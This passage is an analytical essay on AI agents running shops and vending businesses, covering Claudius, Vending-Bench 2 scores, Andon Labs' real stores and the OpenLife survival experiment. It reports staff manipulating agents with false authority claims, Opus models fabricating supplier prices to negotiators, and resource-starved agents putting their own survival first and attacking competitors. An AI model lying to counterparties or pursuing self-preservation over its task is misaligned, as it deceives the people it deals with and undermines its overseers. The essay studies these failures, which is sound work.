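Claudius now did well with honest customers, but its employers' staff kept finding ways to mislead it. One asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Few human shopkeepers would know about that law either, but most would question why a shop selling office snacks should take on the risk of changes in onion prices.

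When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When staff were voting on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", then proposed changing that to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the real chief executive, and the people supervising the project had to take the post back from him.

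Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* did more damage when they got their own machine. According to Futurism, their agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

People fall for false claims of authority too, including emails that pretend to come from the boss, but an experienced manager would at least have asked to see the votes. The agent's customers also had unusual advantages. They could try as often as they liked, at no risk, and tell one another what worked. Suppose an agent sees through 98% of tricks. If customers try 100 different ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is

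$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Training for the average case is even less adequate for a shop agent than for a driverless taxi, because some customers deliberately look for rare cases, whereas a taxi meets them by accident.

Later agents resist some of these tricks. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that about 25 Fortune journalists tested an Andon Labs agent before a conference and asked it for firearms and marijuana. The agent refused, even when one journalist forged a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff and called the request official. But it is probably easier for a model to refuse a gun than a discount, and Claudius had turned down sensitive orders from the beginning.

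The Fortune agent had more trouble with its records. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. He also said he didn't think humans could do much better with the machine in Anthropic's office. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have tested the claim by giving a person the same job.

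### A simulated year

Andon Labs also has a simulated version of the business, *Vending-Bench 2*, which can compare models under the same conditions. It gives a model $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

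The table combines the benchmark's leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each score is a rounded average of five or six runs.

| Model | Money at the end of the year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
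| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

The best score has risen by about $800 a month, though newer models don't always beat their predecessors, as the two latest Opus models show. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs, which built the simulation, that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra made. Andon Labs calculated this figure by assuming sales of the right products at good prices for most of the year, not by measuring a person's performance. A person who started with the same $500 and had to discover everything by email might earn much less.

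Some of the top models have the opposite fault to Claudius. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated suppliers' bids. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid one supplier by about 0.79 and told another supplier that these were its old supplier's prices. Opus 5.5 also refuses refunds to customers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

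So the readiness to please that made Claudius fail as a shopkeeper was not a fixed property of language models. Training and instructions can remove it, but they can also overcorrect. The instructions matter here because they make the model's bank balance the only measure of success in the simulation. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied, so success does not require dishonesty. The evidence from Claude models is less encouraging, since Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that model better behaved than its predecessors but worse at making money.

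The simulation leaves out most of what made the office shop difficult. Its customers can complain, but they don't spend months making up elections and onion contracts. The agent has no employees to manage. A supplier who catches it lying can't sue, and any warning to other suppliers has no effect after the simulated year ends. Demand follows a formula, so the simulation is close to what Jaeger and colleagues call a small world. If their theory is right, agents should do much worse in a real shop.

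### Eggs without a stove

Andon Labs has opened real shops, and so far the agents running them have indeed done worse. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes one of these shops, Andon Market in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a company card, $100,000 and the instruction to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff, and it watches the shop through security cameras. Human attendants greet the customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

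By August the shop had made sales but no profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) had reported one reason in April, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September SFGate report that found no customers. Many new shops lose money in their first months, especially at San Francisco rents, so the loss alone is weak evidence against Luna, and individual decisions are more informative.

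One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but didn't apply the policy until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson thinks a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

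The policy was in Luna's records the whole time, but to find it, Luna had to treat an employee's lateness as a reason to look for a rule about lateness. Better software for storing notes would not have helped with that. This is an everyday example of the relevance problem, which has persisted despite better tools.

The same thing happened at a café that another Andon Labs agent, Mona, runs in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for its odder purchases.

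A language model can explain that eggs need cooking and that canned tomatoes make a soggy sandwich, but Mona didn't use this knowledge when it placed the orders. A person standing in the kitchen would have seen that there was no stove, which gives some support to a weak form of the body claim. It would be useful to know how often a human manager ordering from another city makes such mistakes. A checklist covering how the staff will prepare each ingredient would catch the mistake with the eggs, but somebody has to think of each item on the list, and the next mistake may be about something else.

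It isn't yet clear whether newer models have this weakness to the same degree. Luna's model is older than those at the top of the Vending-Bench table, and no one has published a trial of a newer model running the same shop. Fixes have reduced selling below cost more than any other failure in these experiments. They have reduced gullibility less, and the agents still often fail to notice what matters.

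### Giving an agent something to lose

According to the self-maintenance claim, an agent that doesn't have to keep itself going can't care how things turn out. The models at the top of the table did care, if caring means pursuing an outcome persistently. They pursued a profit through a whole simulated year, changed suppliers when prices were bad, and in some cases lied to get better prices. Claudius seems to fit the claim better, since in the first trial it could explain why its discounts were foolish but kept giving them as if the shop's money didn't matter. However, the top models had no more at stake than Claudius did. They made money even though the outcome may not have been good or bad for the models themselves.

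A shop can make a profit even if its manager's survival doesn't depend on the takings. Volunteers, for example, run charity shops at a profit and keep none of it. The comparison with an AI agent is limited, because volunteers still have lives and reputations of their own.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on various language models and gave them memory, internet access and a way to make payments. Each time an agent used its model, the cost came out of a limited budget, and running out counted as death. The researchers assigned the agents no task, removed a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation, and told the agents that they were artificial life.

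None of the agents earned enough to keep running. The starting balance was $600, and from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned on its own was $5, which a stranger paid in mid-June for a book of essays it had written and published. By then, about five weeks had passed since the allowance removed most of the risk of running out of money.

The agents adapted by giving up mass posting, which had brought little response, and concentrating on writing that only they could produce. After one agent accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender, the agents began keeping records of whom to trust. But agents with assigned tasks also change tactics when something fails. Masumori and colleagues had no comparison group without budget pressure, and they kept changing the software during the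 trial, so they can't show that the threat of exhausting their budget made the agents more competent.

They did notice, however, that a model that solves assigned problems well is "markedly weaker" at finding and solving the problems that would keep it going. Part of the difficulty came from websites that demand phone numbers and use tests meant to keep programs out. Still, the contrast is large with Vending-Bench, where someone had already supplied the business, the location and the goal. GPT-6 Sol's earnings over a simulated year there would have covered the $104 in fees for using the model more than a hundred times over.

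Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* falls between the two. The goal is still profit, but the models have to come up with their own businesses and run them in the real world. Andon Labs displays 15 of these businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and ten had sold nothing. These are new ventures with tiny losses, and most human start-ups would look bad at the same stage. But the result is consistent with Jaeger's view that current AI is better at solving problems than at finding ones worth solving.

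A defender of the self-maintenance claim can fairly say that a budget is a poor substitute for a metabolism. An OpenLife agent doesn't produce or repair the computers it runs on, and Masumori and colleagues don't claim that it maintains itself as an organism does. The weaker idea, that a threat to its existence makes an agent try harder or notice more, would be easy to test. Researchers could run the same model through Vending-Bench twice, once as usual and once with its running costs deducted from its sales and a permanent shutdown if the money ran out. They could then compare the two balances, leaving out the running costs.

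Such a stake could also make an agent worse at its job. In an earlier simulation by two of the OpenLife researchers, language-model agents that were short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned task and attacked competitors. An agent managing a shop might similarly spend the shop's takings on keeping itself running.
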